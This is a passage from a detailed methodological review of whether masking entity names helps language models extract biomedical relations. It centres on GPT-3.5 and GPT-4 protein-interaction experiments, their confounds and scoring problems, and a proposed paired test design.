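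Markers close even that gap with every name still visible. The paper's explanation is that markers seem to prevent overfitting while preserving useful information about the entities. But markers don't hide the names, so clearer marking of the pair looks like a better explanation. Visible names did no measurable harm here, but they added at most half a point over the best masked version.

*Biomedical Relation Extraction Using Dependency Graph and Decoder-Enhanced Transformer Model* compared names and placeholders on the same two datasets in 2023 and found larger differences. Its placeholders, @DRUG$, @CHEM$ and @PROT$, kept the entity types. On drug interactions, masking raised the accuracy of SciFive, a version of Google's T5 language model trained on biomedical text, from 88.1% to 90.3%. On ChemProt, masking lowered SciFive's accuracy from 84.1% to 82.2% and that of a scientific version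 of BERT from 81.7% to 78.5%.

These results only partly support a rule of masking drug names and keeping protein names. The gain on drugs comes from a version of the task that leaves out pairs that don't interact, so the model only has to name the kind of interaction. With those pairs included, SciFive scored 94.1% with and without masking. On ChemProt, GPT-Neo, an open model in the style of GPT-3, did slightly better with placeholders (82.8%) than with the original names (82.0%).

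### Whether the advantage of names is itself a shortcut

Whenever a model does better with names than with masks, supporters of masking can reply that the gain may come from names that appear in both the training and test data, as they may in ChemProt.

Dai and colleagues' figures show why this worry is reasonable. They compared replacing a name with its type to keeping the name and adding its type beside it, on six datasets that include SciERC, from computer science papers, and RadGraph, from radiology reports. Re-TACRED is a version of TACRED with corrected labels and clearer definitions. Their table also gives the F1 of a model that saw only the two names.

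| Dataset | Names only, no sentence | Type replaces name | Type added beside name |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDI 2013 | 13.8% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| TACRED | 47.2% | 71.9% | 73.9% |
| i2b2 2010 | 63.9% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Re-TACRED | 65.8% | 86.5% | 90.7% |
| SciERC | 67.9% | 88.2% | 89.8% |
| RadGraph | 92.8% | 92.6% | 95.9% |

Keeping the names helped on all six datasets, by 2.3 points on average. But it helped least on drug interactions, where names alone reveal almost nothing, and on RadGraph a model given only the names did as well as one given the sentence with the names removed. A shortcut would produce roughly this pattern, but so would domain knowledge, since names that carry more meaning should also predict more by themselves.

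Zhou and Chen tried to answer this objection by removing every test example that contained an entity from the training set, which left 4,599 examples in TACRED and 3,815 in Re-TACRED. They compared replacing names with typed placeholders to keeping the names and adding typed markers around them. On TACRED, the larger version of BERT scored 77.0% with names and 75.8% without them. On Re-TACRED, it scored 89.8% with names and 85.6% without them. Since the model could not have learned these names from the training labels, names repeated from the training set can't explain the advantage.

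RoBERTa's gap on TACRED was much wider, 78.7% against 69.4%, but it overstates the value of names. The placeholders were symbols that RoBERTa had not seen in pretraining, and it handles such symbols badly. On the full TACRED test set, changing the typed markers from punctuation to new symbols lowered its score by 3.6 points, even though the names were not masked.

Another version of the objection is that names help models reproduce annotators' mistakes. Zhou and Chen suspect that some TACRED annotators looked only at the two entities, not the whole sentence. A model that did the same would score higher by matching their wrong labels. When Zhou and Chen removed the doubtful labels from the test set, the gain from adding types to markers did shrink, from 3.2 points to 1.5 for the larger BERT. If the advantage of names came from the same mistakes, it should also be smaller on cleaner data. Yet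 for BERT it was larger on the cleaner Re-TACRED than on TACRED, and Dai and colleagues' results show the same difference. This is some of the best evidence that names help for legitimate reasons, although Re-TACRED also changed the definitions of some relations, so the two datasets differ in more than label quality.

Zhou and Chen's filter can't remove the effect of pretraining. A company that never appears in TACRED's training set may have a long Wikipedia article, and BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia. The model could be using the name to infer what sort of company it is, or to retrieve a memorised fact such as who founded it.

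## What happened when protein names were hidden from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Evaluation of GPT and BERT-based models on identifying proteinprotein interactions*, Rehana, Çam and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sentences with protein names either visible or masked. Unlike the models that Zhou and Chen tested, these prompted models had no training labels for the task, so any help from visible names must come from pretraining or the prompt.

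This preprint contains the full tables of scores. Rehana and colleagues state the aim of ruling out data leakage through the names only in the 2024 journal version, and they don't explain there what might leak. The three datasets date from 2007 or earlier, and the training data of both GPT models ran to September 2021, so it could have included the same interactions in other papers, or even the datasets themselves with the answers.

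### Six versions of the prompt

Rehana and colleagues used the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI released on 13 June 2023. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0, because higher temperatures made the output format less consistent and slightly lowered the scores. They ran each experiment ten times and averaged the results. In each run, they shuffled the order of models, prompts and data in case the models behaved differently at different times.

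The researchers divided each dataset by document into ten folds to cross-validate the BERT models. The GPT models were not fine-tuned, so for them a fold was just a batch of sentences to put into one prompt. Some batches were too long for the models, so the researchers split them into two or three parts.

Three of the six settings used the original sentences. In the first, which used a plain prompt, the models had to list every interacting pair and name the type of interaction. For example, one row of GPT-4's output on LLL links rocG to SigL with the words "transcribed by". The second setting added a dictionary of all the protein names in the dataset. The third used a normalised dictionary, in lower case and without spaces or most punctuation. On LLL, normalising removes the capital letter that biologists who study bacteria use to tell the protein GerE from its gene, gerE, leaving only "gere".

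The other three settings used masked sentences, with one copy for each candidate pair. The models had to answer TRUE if the sentence showed a "demonstrable interaction between PROTEIN1 and PROTEIN2", and FALSE otherwise.

In the first masked setting, the batches matched the BERT folds, so one prompt could contain several copies of a sentence that differed only in their labels. The researchers worried that this would confuse the models, so they added one setting in which no batch repeated a sentence and another in which each prompt contained a single sentence.

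To choose the plain prompt, the researchers divided it into seven parts, such as the main instruction and the output format. They tried 458 variations and kept the version of each part that gave GPT-3.5 the highest F1. They then adapted the resulting prompt for masked sentences and tried variations of that too. The paper doesn't mention using separate sentences for this search, so the prompts may be slightly overfitted to the test sentences. They may also suit GPT-3.5 better than GPT-4, which was too expensive to use for the search.

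### Lower scores on LLL, higher scores on IEPA

The table gives the average F1 for each model in each setting.

| Input | LLL, GPT-3.5 | LLL, GPT-4 | IEPA, GPT-3.5 | IEPA, GPT-4 | HPRD50, GPT-3.5 | HPRD50, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, plain prompt | 70.1% | 80.1% | 25.5% | 34.2% | 51.0% | 55.3% |
| Names, with dictionary | 76.7% | 86.5% | 31.3% | 48.4% | 52.9% | 57.2% |
| Names, with normalised dictionary | 71.4% | 85.2% | 30.8% | 43.8% | 50.5% | 59.0% |
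| Masked, in batches | 52.7% | 64.7% | 50.6% | 64.0% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Masked, no repeated sentence in a batch | 42.3% | 60.7% | 39.3% | 55.9% | 57.3% | 61.2% |
| Masked, one sentence at a time | 12.6% | 66.3% | 15.3% | 71.5% | 49.1% | 65.0% |

Compared with the plain prompt, giving GPT-4 one masked sentence at a time lowered its F1 by 14 points on LLL but raised it by 37 on IEPA and 10 on HPRD50. If GPT-4 had mainly been using the names to recall correct answers, hiding them should have lowered all three scores. Only the LLL score fell, and that could be because GPT-4 was now judging pairs instead of listing them.

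The gain on HPRD50 also depends on the masked setting. With masked sentences in batches, GPT-4 scored 54.6%, below its 55.3% with the plain prompt. On LLL and IEPA, all three masked settings changed the score in the same direction.

Precision and recall show what kind of mistakes the models made. The next table compares the plain prompt with one masked sentence at a time.

| Model and dataset | Precision, names | Recall, names | Precision, masked | Recall, masked |
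|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, LLL | 84.4% | 78.4% | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4, IEPA | 23.7% | 64.9% | 65.7% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, HPRD50 | 44.8% | 75.2% | 50.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-3.5, LLL | 68.6% | 74.0% | 45.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-3.5, IEPA | 17.6% | 53.4% | 79.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HPRD50 | 40.6% | 73.9% | 66.4% | 44.7% |

(The F1 scores don't exactly match these figures, presumably because the researchers averaged F1 separately over folds and runs.)

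On IEPA, GPT-4 with visible names found almost two-thirds of the interactions, but more than three-quarters of the pairs it listed counted as wrong. Most of the 37-point gain from hiding the names came from listing fewer of these wrong pairs. This is unexpected if GPT-4 was using the names to recall memorised answers, since those answers should be right.

On HPRD50 with masked names, GPT-4 found 95% of the interactions, but only half of its TRUE answers were correct. Its F1 of 65.0% is higher than the 55% for always answering TRUE, though much of its high recall came from answering TRUE so readily. On LLL, its masked F1 of 66.3% is no higher than the score for always answering TRUE. It could still distinguish some pairs, since its precision was 64% on a dataset where about half the pairs interact, but F1 reflects little of that ability.

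GPT-3.5, by contrast, missed most of the interactions when given one masked sentence at a time. On LLL it found about 16 of the 164 interactions, a recall of 9.5%, and its F1 fell to 12.6%. It did almost as badly on IEPA. Rehana and colleagues point out that its precision on IEPA was the highest of any GPT setting, but a model can easily have high precision if it answers TRUE only in the clearest cases.

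Masking alone can't explain this drop, because GPT-3.5's recall was five times as high (47.5%) when it received the masked LLL sentences in batches. The difference must come from the wording of the prompt or from giving the model one sentence at a time. Across the three masked settings, GPT-3.5's F1 on LLL varied by 40 points, a larger difference than masking appeared to make for GPT-4 on any dataset.

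### Longer names and repeated sentences

Rehana and colleagues suggest that masking helped on IEPA and HPRD50 because those datasets have longer protein names. They reason that short placeholders could make sentences easier to process if a model has trouble with long sequences. The names in their dictionaries average 4.92 characters for LLL, 8.75 for HPRD50 and 11.8 for IEPA. GPT-4's results with one-at-a-time masking follow the same order: it did worse on LLL, modestly better on HPRD50 and much better on IEPA.

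However, three datasets can fall into the same order by chance, and masking shortens the sentences so little that the explanation seems weak. "PROTEIN1" has eight characters. Replacing an average HPRD50 name with it shortens the sentence by less than one character, and replacing an average IEPA name shortens it by about four. GPT-4 could read 8,192 tokens at once (a token is a word or a piece of one), and almost every sentence in these datasets had fewer than 200 tokens when the researchers prepared it for BERT.

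Masking also made the batches longer, turning the 486 sentences of IEPA into 817 masked copies, yet GPT-4's score in batches rose from 34.2% to 64.0%. If long input had caused the low score, the extra copies should have lowered it further.

The average name lengths are also only a rough guide to what the models read, because they count every distinct name in the dictionary once. A rare name of 54 characters, the longest in IEPA, counts as much as one that appears in a hundred sentences. A better test would compare proteins with long and short names within IEPA, but the paper doesn't report one. Long names might also matter because the plain prompt required the models to write them out, but the difficulty would then be in listing pairs rather than in reading the names.

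The researchers' other possible explanation is that near-identical copies of a sentence in one prompt affected the models' answers, even though the prompt told the models to treat each sentence separately. Their results give this mixed support. Removing the repeats lowered F1 for both models on LLL and IEPA, by 4 to 11 points, and raised it only on HPRD50. Perhaps the copies sometimes helped by letting a model compare one candidate pair with another. On all three datasets, GPT-4 did better with one sentence at a time than with batches, but GPT-3.5 did worse.

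Rehana and colleagues also conclude from the dictionary results that domain knowledge helps. The dictionary raised GPT-4's F1 by 6 points on LLL, 14 on IEPA and 2 on HPRD50. But it only listed protein names, not what the proteins do. A model could learn from it which words the dataset treats as proteins, and masked sentences also provide that information. On IEPA, the dictionary prompt is therefore a fairer baseline than the plain prompt, and using it reduces masking's gain from 37 points to 23.

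### The comparison with BERT

The experiment also included BioBERT, PubMedBERT and SciBERT, three BERT models pretrained on biomedical or scientific text. Rehana and colleagues fine-tuned and tested all three on masked sentences only. The table compares their F1 scores with GPT-4's.

| Model and input | LLL | IEPA | HPRD50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT, masked | 86.8% | 78.8% | 75.0% |
| PubMedBERT, masked | 85.4% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
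| SciBERT, masked | 84.7% | 75.5% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, masked, one sentence at a time | 66.3% | 71.5% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4, names with dictionary | 86.5% | 48.4% | 57.2% |

Without a run on the original sentences for comparison, the BERT scores don't show whether masking helped or hurt. BioBERT, a small model, reached 87% on LLL without seeing any protein names, so the wording of the masked sentences is enough to predict most of the labels. It may have done this partly by learning patterns specific to the dataset.

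The paper's abstract calls GPT-4 "comparable" to the best BERT models on LLL, based on scores of 86.5% for GPT-4 and 86.8% for BioBERT. But GPT-4 reached that score with the names visible and with a dictionary that the researchers had compiled from the dataset, including the test sentences. On masked sentences, it was 20 points behind BioBERT. Neither version's abstract mentions masking, so someone who reads only the abstract would not know that the two scores come from different inputs.

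The BERT scores may also be slightly too high. According to the preprint, the researchers chose the training settings, such as the learning rate, by average F1 on the test sets, which would give the models an unfair advantage. The journal version has "validation" where the preprint has "test", but the settings and headline scores are the same in both. If the preprint is right, the advantage is probably small, because the researchers chose one group of settings for all the models and datasets.

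### Newer models, with the names visible

These GPT models are now more than three years old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. A search found no repeat of the masking comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, although one may exist. *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (Mraz, Curk and Zupan, 2026) lists entity masking among the methods that future work could try. Recent studies do show how newer models perform when the names are visible.

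Zhao and Goto (2025), in *Can Frontier LLMs Replace Annotators in Biomedical Text Mining?*, examined why the June 2023 version of GPT-4 trailed fine-tuned BERT models on most biomedical datasets. Many of its errors were reasonable readings of the text that broke the annotators' rules. On a dataset about chemicals that cause diseases, it reported 2.88 relations per text, while the annotators marked 2.16. Zhao and Goto also argue that strict output formats leave a model no room to reason before it answers. That criticism applies to Rehana and colleagues' masked prompts, which required a TRUE or FALSE answer and, in the batched version, prohibited any explanation. When Zhao and Goto gave frontier models relevant passages from the annotation guidelines and room to reason, the models approached or beat the best BERT-based results.

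Mraz and colleagues tested Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, two families of medium-sized open models, on 400 abstracts about genes, diseases, chemicals and genetic variants. The models saw a few worked examples in the prompt but had no fine-tuning. The best of them reached an F1 of 44%, compared with 56% for a fine-tuned PubMedBERT. When rare and common relation types counted equally, the prompted models scored higher, at 45% against 38%. Much of the gap in overall F1 came from a category called "Association", which annotators used when they could not settle on anything more specific.

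Their study compares judging one pair at a time with listing all the relations at once, keeping the names visible in both tasks. Rehana and colleagues made the same change of task when they masked the names. Without a reasoning step, the largest Gemma model scored 68% at identifying related pairs when it judged them one by one and 60% when it listed them. So changing the task can move the score by several points without any masking.

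One Qwen model gives an even closer parallel to GPT-3.5's collapse. It scored 17% when it judged pairs one at a time without reasoning first, and 67% with reasoning switched on. Every name was visible in both runs, so a model can fail badly at one-at-a-time questions for reasons unrelated to hidden names.

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the strongest model in these studies. In *ANCHOR-RE*, Ming, Han and colleagues (2026) gave it single sentences with a marked pair and asked which relation, if any, the sentence stated. With a simple prompt, it scored 93.7% on ChemProt and 76.9% on drug interactions. This version of ChemProt leaves out unrelated pairs, so GPT-5 only had to choose among five kinds of relation. The drug interaction dataset includes unrelated pairs, which make up 83% of the total, so a program that always answered "no relation" would have scored higher than GPT-5, at about 83%.

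GPT-5's main error was reporting relations that the annotators had not found. Ming and colleagues reduced this by adding labelled examples to the prompt and using a second step to check each positive answer against a list of typical errors. The score on drug interactions rose to 88.1%, close to the 87.8% achieved by an earlier fine-tuned system. The false positives could come from memorised interactions, which the model reports even when a sentence merely mentions both drugs, or from a general tendency to report relations too readily. Masking the drug names and counting the false positives again would help to distinguish these explanations, provided that the task stayed the same.

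Ming and colleagues guarded against leakage differently, by running their system on 100 articles published in 2026, after GPT-5's training data ended. One of them checked 500 of the relations the system reported and found that 69% were correct. GPT-5 could not have memorised these articles, but its training data could still have contained many of the same facts, because new papers often restate old findings. Masking is aimed at this second problem. The check also covered only relations the system reported, so it does not show how many the system missed.

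*Interaction-finder* (Chapman and Lassmann, 2026) addresses the same worry while leaving the names visible. It describes a tool that uses a language model to collect associations, such as those between genes and diseases, from full articles. The tool attaches quoted passages to every association and checks them against the source text, so a curator can read the quotation to see whether the paper supports the claim. A real quotation may still fail to state the relation, but a person can catch that mistake much more easily than one in an answer with no quotation.

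## Whether the score changes came from the names or from a changed task

Rehana and colleagues changed the task at the same time as they hid the protein names, so the scores arguably can't show that hiding the names changed GPT-4's performance. Someone who favours masking could cite GPT-4's 37-point gain on IEPA as a sign that the names had been misleading the model, and someone who favours keeping the names could cite its 14-point fall on LLL as a sign that it had lost information it needed. Both readings assume that hiding the names caused the change.

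GPT can list the interacting pairs in a sentence or judge one marked pair, and the names can be visible or hidden in either task. The experiment tested two of these four combinations.

| Task | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| List every interacting pair | Tested | Not tested |
| Judge one marked pair | Not tested | Tested |

The two tested combinations differ in both task and names, so a difference between their scores could come from either.

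### What else changed with the names

The preprint's supplement contains the prompts. The table compares the plain prompt for ordinary sentences with the prompt for one masked sentence at a time.

| Part of the task | Ordinary sentences | Masked sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Pair in question | None marked | PROTEIN1 and PROTEIN2 |
| Finding the names | Left to GPT | Already done in the dataset |
| Instruction | "infer every pair" | Decide if there is a "demonstrable interaction" |
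| Answer | Two names and a type of interaction | TRUE or FALSE |
| Correct if | The names match an interacting pair | The answer matches the label |

To list the interactions in the GerE sentence, GPT has to recognise that cotD counts as a protein for this purpose and copy its name in a form that the scoring accepts. It doesn't have to do either when the names are masked, so even a model with no memorised knowledge of *Bacillus subtilis* could score differently on the two tasks.

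The wording may matter as well. "Infer" seems to invite more generous answers than "demonstrable", and the researchers tuned the two prompts separately. (As the supplement prints it, the masked prompt's list of placeholders includes PROTEIN twice and omits PROTEIN2, though this may only be a misprint.)

Scores can change substantially even when every name stays visible, as two versions of the preprint show. The first version, *Evaluation of GPT and BERT-based models on identifying protein-protein interactions* (2023), covered only LLL. It used GPT-4 through the ChatGPT website with a shorter prompt, and GPT-4 scored 66.6% without a dictionary. The later version used a new prompt and the June 2023 release of GPT-4, which scored 80.1%. That 13.5-point rise is nearly as large as the fall that followed masking.

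By coincidence, GPT-4's precision and recall in the first version (74.0% and 62.4%) were nearly the same as its later scores on masked sentences in batches (74.0% and 62.5%). The prompt, the model release and the means of access all changed between versions, so the rise can't be attributed to any one of them. But it shows that a 14-point difference on LLL can arise for reasons unrelated to names.

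### Wrong answers that were not in the dataset

On IEPA, the published scores show that many of GPT-4's errors with visible names were pairs outside the dataset's candidate set. IEPA has 335 interacting pairs, and GPT-4's recall with the plain prompt was 64.9%, so it found 335 × 0.649 ≈ 218 of them. Its precision was 23.7%, so it must have listed 218 / 0.237 ≈ 920 pairs in all, which is more than the dataset's 817 candidate pairs.

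GPT-4 listed about 920 pairs, of which about 218 counted as correct and 702 as wrong. IEPA contains only 482 non-interacting pairs, so even if GPT-4 had listed all of them, at least 702 − 482 = 220 errors would remain. These must have other causes, such as names the annotators never marked, names written in a form that the scoring did not recognise, or repeated pairs. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 leaves at least 356 such errors.

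These counts are approximate because the published scores are averages over folds and runs. But the surplus would disappear only if GPT-4's precision over the whole dataset were at least 218 / 700, or 31%, and the reported average is 24%. The true surplus is probably well above 220, which is what it would be if GPT-4 got every non-interacting pair wrong.

A likely explanation is that IEPA's annotation is based on a list of only 16 names, as Pyysalo and colleagues reported. (Rehana and colleagues' dictionary for IEPA has 130 entries, presumably because it includes variants of those names.) A sentence about two of the listed chemicals may also report that a protein not on the list activates an enzyme. If GPT-4 lists that interaction, it loses a point even though it read the sentence correctly.

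The number of pairs that GPT-4 listed per sentence fits this explanation.

| Dataset | Annotated interactions per sentence | Pairs GPT-4 listed per sentence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | 2.1 | 2.0 | 84% |
| HPRD50 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 45% |
| IEPA | 0.7 | 1.9 | 24% |

GPT-4 listed about two pairs per sentence in all three datasets, but the number of annotated interactions fell by two-thirds from LLL to IEPA, and GPT-4's precision fell too. Either the IEPA sentences report about two interactions each and the annotators recorded fewer, or GPT-4 tends to list about two pairs regardless of the text. Either way, the low precision on IEPA has little to do with memorised names.

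The first version of the preprint includes an example of such a pair from GPT-3's output on LLL. For a sentence that appears to be about proteins that block sigma factors, GPT-3 listed "AsiA" as an inhibitor of "sigma 70". AsiA is a viral protein that does block sigma 70, which is part of a bacterium's machinery for reading genes. But neither name is in the dictionary that the researchers compiled from LLL's annotations, so the pair could not count as correct, even if the sentence states it.

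Spelling could cause further mismatches. LLL's dictionary has separate entries for "sigma(F)", "sigmaF" and "sigma F", which are the same protein. If the scoring required an exact match, a model that wrote "sigmaF" for "sigma(F)" would be marked as giving a wrong pair and missing an interaction. The researchers don't explain in the preprint or its supplement how they matched the listed names to the annotated ones, but their published code should show this. Rescoring the original outputs on annotated pairs alone would show how much of the IEPA gain remains.

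### How much of the IEPA gain could be scoring

GPT-4's results with the protein dictionary, which left every name visible, make it possible to narrow this down.

| GPT-4 on IEPA | Interactions found, of 335 | Pairs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Names, plain prompt | 218 | 702 |
| Names, with dictionary | 264 | 482 |
| Masked, one sentence at a time | 266 | 139 |

With the dictionary, GPT-4 found almost as many interactions as it did with the names hidden. The remaining 23-point difference in F1 comes almost entirely from pairs that counted as wrong, and a scoring problem would inflate their number.

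The 482 errors with the dictionary equal the number of non-interacting pairs in IEPA, so the count doesn't prove here that any errors lay outside the annotated pairs. But if none did, GPT-4 would have had to list every non-interacting pair, and it correctly rejected about 71% of those pairs when the names were hidden.

Suppose instead that GPT-4 had misjudged only 139 annotated pairs with the dictionary, the same number as with masking, and that its other errors lay outside the annotated pairs. If only annotated pairs counted, its F1 would have been

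F1 = 2 × 264 / (2 × 264 + 139 + 71) ≈ 72%,

where 71 is the number of interactions it missed. That is the same as its score with the names hidden. This is a hypothetical case, and the true figure could be much lower. But it means that the largest gain in the experiment is compatible with names having no effect at all.

The fall on LLL is harder to attribute to the changed task. Unannotated pairs and mismatched names can only lower the score with visible names, so correcting for them would make the fall larger. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 found about 129 of LLL's interactions and listed 24 wrong pairs. When given one masked sentence at a time, it found 118 and wrongly answered TRUE for 67 pairs. This decline on both measures is the experiment's best evidence that hiding names removed something useful.

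The change of task could still account for this. A model asked to list the interactions in the GerE sentence has little reason to pair cotD with cotA. Asking it directly about cotD and cotA, in a sentence full of verbs such as "stimulates" and "inhibits", might lead it to answer yes. The way GPT-4 received the masked sentences also made a large difference. When they came in batches, it wrongly answered TRUE to only about 36 pairs, but it also found fewer interactions (102).

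### What an F1 score hides

F1 creates another problem, even for the masked sentences, where every answer concerns an annotated pair. A program that answers yes to everything has a recall of 1, and its precision equals p, the share of pairs that interact. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p).

On LLL, 164 of the 330 pairs interact, so p is 0.497 and the F1 is 66.4%. *Protein-protein interaction extraction with feature selection by evaluating contribution levels* uses a version of this program as one of its baselines, called "co-occurrence" because it treats any two proteins in the same sentence as interacting.

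GPT-4 scored 66.3% on LLL when given one masked sentence at a time, which is no better than that baseline. The fair baseline may be closer to the 70.3% that Tikk and colleagues found for methods that accepted every pair, because they also averaged over ten parts of the dataset.

To see whether GPT-4 did more than say yes, we need its specificity, the share of non-interacting pairs that it correctly rejects. A program that always answers yes has a specificity of zero. The published scores don't include this measure, but they contain enough information to estimate it:

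false positives = interactions found × (1 / precision − 1)

specificity = 1 − false positives / non-interacting pairs.

For LLL, this gives 118 × (1 / 0.637 − 1) ≈ 67 false positives among 166 non-interacting pairs, and a specificity of about 60%. The table shows GPT-4's results when given one masked sentence at a time.

| Dataset | F1 of always answering yes | GPT-4's F1 | Recall | Specificity | Pairs that interact | Pairs GPT-4 called TRUE |
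|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | 66.4% | 66.3% | 72% | 60% | 50% | 56% |
| IEPA | 58.2% | 71.5% | 79% | 71% | 41% | 50% |
| HPRD50 | 54.7% | 65.0% | 95% | 43% | 38% | 71% |

On LLL, GPT-4 answered TRUE to 72% of the interacting pairs and 40% of the others, a clear difference that its F1 does not reflect. BioBERT did better on the same masked text after fine-tuning, with a specificity of 81% to 85% on the three datasets. GPT-3.5 showed no skill on LLL, answering TRUE to about 10% of the interacting pairs and 11% of the others, though precision based on so few TRUE answers is unreliable.

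On HPRD50, by contrast, F1 overstates how well GPT-4 did. GPT-4 labelled 71% of the pairs TRUE, but only 38% interact. Comparing the three masked settings shows how much this bias towards TRUE contributed to the F1.

| GPT-4 on masked HPRD50 | Recall | Specificity | Pairs called TRUE | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In batches | 56% | 73% | 38% | 54.6% |
| No repeated sentence in a batch | 71% | 69% | 46% | 61.2% |
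| One sentence at a time | 95% | 43% | 71% | 65.0% |

F1 rises as GPT-4 answers TRUE more often, but its ability to separate interacting from non-interacting pairs doesn't always rise with it. A simple measure of that ability is the share of interacting pairs called TRUE minus the share of non-interacting pairs called TRUE. The difference is 29 points for the batches, 40 when no batch repeats a sentence, and 39 for one sentence at a time. So the change to one sentence at a time, which raised F1 by almost 4 points, made GPT-4 more likely to answer TRUE but no better at separating the pairs.

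This weakens the claim that masking helped on HPRD50, because part of the 10-point gain there reflects a bias towards answering yes. We can't calculate specificity exactly for the plain prompt, because some of the wrong pairs may lie outside the dataset's candidate pairs, but it was at least 44% on HPRD50 and at least 86% on LLL.

### Tagged proteins in a later study

A later study of prompted models comes closer to separating pair marking from masking. In *The influence of prompt engineering on large language models*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini on six protein datasets, including LLL, IEPA and HPRD50. They designed six kinds of prompt, from basic questions about interactions to "entity-tagged formats". Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest on most of the datasets.

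| Dataset | GPT-4, listing with names and dictionary | GPT-4, one masked sentence at a time | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | 86.5% | 66.3% | 90.3% |
| IEPA | 48.4% | 71.5% | 68.2% |
| HPRD50 | 57.2% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

Gemini's score on LLL resembles GPT-4's with visible names, while its scores on IEPA and HPRD50 resemble GPT-4's with hidden names. If the best prompts marked the proteins but left their names visible, these scores would fit the explanation that names help on LLL and that marking the pair accounts for the gains on IEPA and HPRD50. The IEPA result would be especially informative, because Gemini would have come within about 3 points of GPT-4's masked score without any masking.

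But "entity-tagged" can mean that tags surround visible names or that tags replace them, and if the tags replace the names, the scores would offer no such support. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also a different model, and the best prompt may differ between datasets. The safest comparison is GPT-4 on LLL, where it scored 87.3% in this study and 86.5% in Rehana and colleagues' work. The similar scores suggest that GPT-4's high score on LLL doesn't depend on one particular prompt, but they don't show what the names contributed.

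Chang and colleagues also found a "positive prediction bias", which fits GPT-4's tendency to answer TRUE on HPRD50. They report better performance after "evaluation refinement". If this means that they changed how they scored answers, it is another sign that some apparent errors by prompted models come from the scoring.

### The missing comparison

A test of masking needs at least one of the two combinations that Rehana and colleagues left out. The more useful one is judging a marked pair with the names visible. With it, the total change in F1 splits into two parts:

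F1(judge, hidden) − F1(list, visible) = [F1(judge, visible) − F1(list, visible)] + [F1(judge, hidden) − F1(judge, visible)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing the task, and the second is the effect of hiding the names. Rehana and colleagues measured only their sum, which for GPT-4 was +37 points on IEPA and −14 on LLL. The +37 could be, for example, a task effect of +40 plus a masking effect of −3. Mraz and colleagues found an 8-point gap between judging and listing, which suggests that changing the task affects scores, though their datasets were different.

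Simply restoring the names won't do, because the placeholders also mark the pair. *Exploring transformer models*, a recent comparison of models on biomedical datasets, replaces both proteins in the candidate pair with the tag @PROTEIN$ and leaves others, such as p53, in the text. Without the tags, nothing would show which proteins the question is about. The solution is to put the same markers in both versions of the sentence:

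| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Names visible | [1: GerE] stimulates [2: cotD] transcription and inhibits cotA transcription |
| Names hidden | [1: PROTEIN] stimulates [2: PROTEIN] transcription and inhibits PROTEIN transcription |

Both versions can then use the same prompt, for example one asking whether the sentence reports an interaction between the two marked proteins. Researchers should choose the prompt's wording using sentences outside the test set, and keep the batch size and settings the same. They should also report recall and specificity separately, so that a general shift towards answering yes doesn't look like better reading.

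Two larger datasets, BioInfer and AIMed, would also allow a fair test of listing. According to *A realistic assessment of methods for extracting gene/protein interactions from free text*, BioInfer's annotators marked every protein, gene and RNA in its 1,100 sentences and all the interactions between them. AIMed's 225 abstracts include some added because they report no interactions. With more complete annotation, fewer correct readings should count as errors. Pyysalo and colleagues add that, of their five datasets, only BioInfer annotates negative statements, where a memorised interaction is most likely to conflict with the text.

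Both versions use the same sentences, so the analysis should compare them sentence by sentence. The scores for each of the ten folds of LLL, reported in the first version of the preprint, show why. Adding a dictionary of original names raised GPT-4's average F1 from 66.6% to 76.9%, but the folds vary greatly in difficulty, with scores on the plain prompt ranging from 36% to 100%.

If we treat the two sets of ten scores as unrelated, the standard error of the 10-point gain is about 8 points, so the gain could easily be chance. Subtracting the scores fold by fold largely cancels out the differences in difficulty between folds. This lowers the standard error to about 4 points, and the gain then looks likely to be real. Repeating the experiment can't cancel out those differences. The ten runs in the later version reduce random variation in GPT's answers, but LLL still has only 77 sentences from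 44 publications.

An even finer comparison uses individual candidate pairs. Let b be the number that a model gets right only when the names are visible, and c the number that it gets right only when they are hidden. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the pairs on which the two versions agree and calculates

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If hiding the names changed whether GPT-4 was right on 40 of LLL's 330 pairs, the split between pairs it newly got right and pairs it newly got wrong would have to be at least 27 to 13, in either direction, to be significant. Pairs from the same article aren't independent, so researchers should also check the result by resampling whole articles.

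The two counts are worth reporting even when they are equal. If b and c are both 20, accuracy is the same with and without names, even though masking changed 40 answers. Reading those 40 sentences could reveal signs that a name had supplied either useful background or a memorised answer.

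## What placeholders fail to hide and what they distort

Rehana and colleagues did not compare scores with and without masking while keeping the marked pair and the prompt the same. Even in that comparison, the difference in score would show what memorised names contribute only if masking stopped the model from knowing which proteins the sentence is about and changed nothing else. The rest of the sentence may reveal the names, in which case the model can still use what it memorised and the difference is too small. Masking can also damage the sentence, which lowers the masked score for reasons unrelated to memory and makes the difference too large.

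### What stays visible

Cuccarese separates obvious leaks, such as the name itself, from subtle ones, which are details that correlate with identity strongly enough to reveal it. One subtle leak is the 42% mutation frequency of KRAS in colorectal cancer. Cuccarese advises listing such details before masking, then rescaling them, grouping them into ranges or dropping them. In the test on companies, for example, all figures were relative to the company's sector, because market value and sector together identify most of the largest firms.

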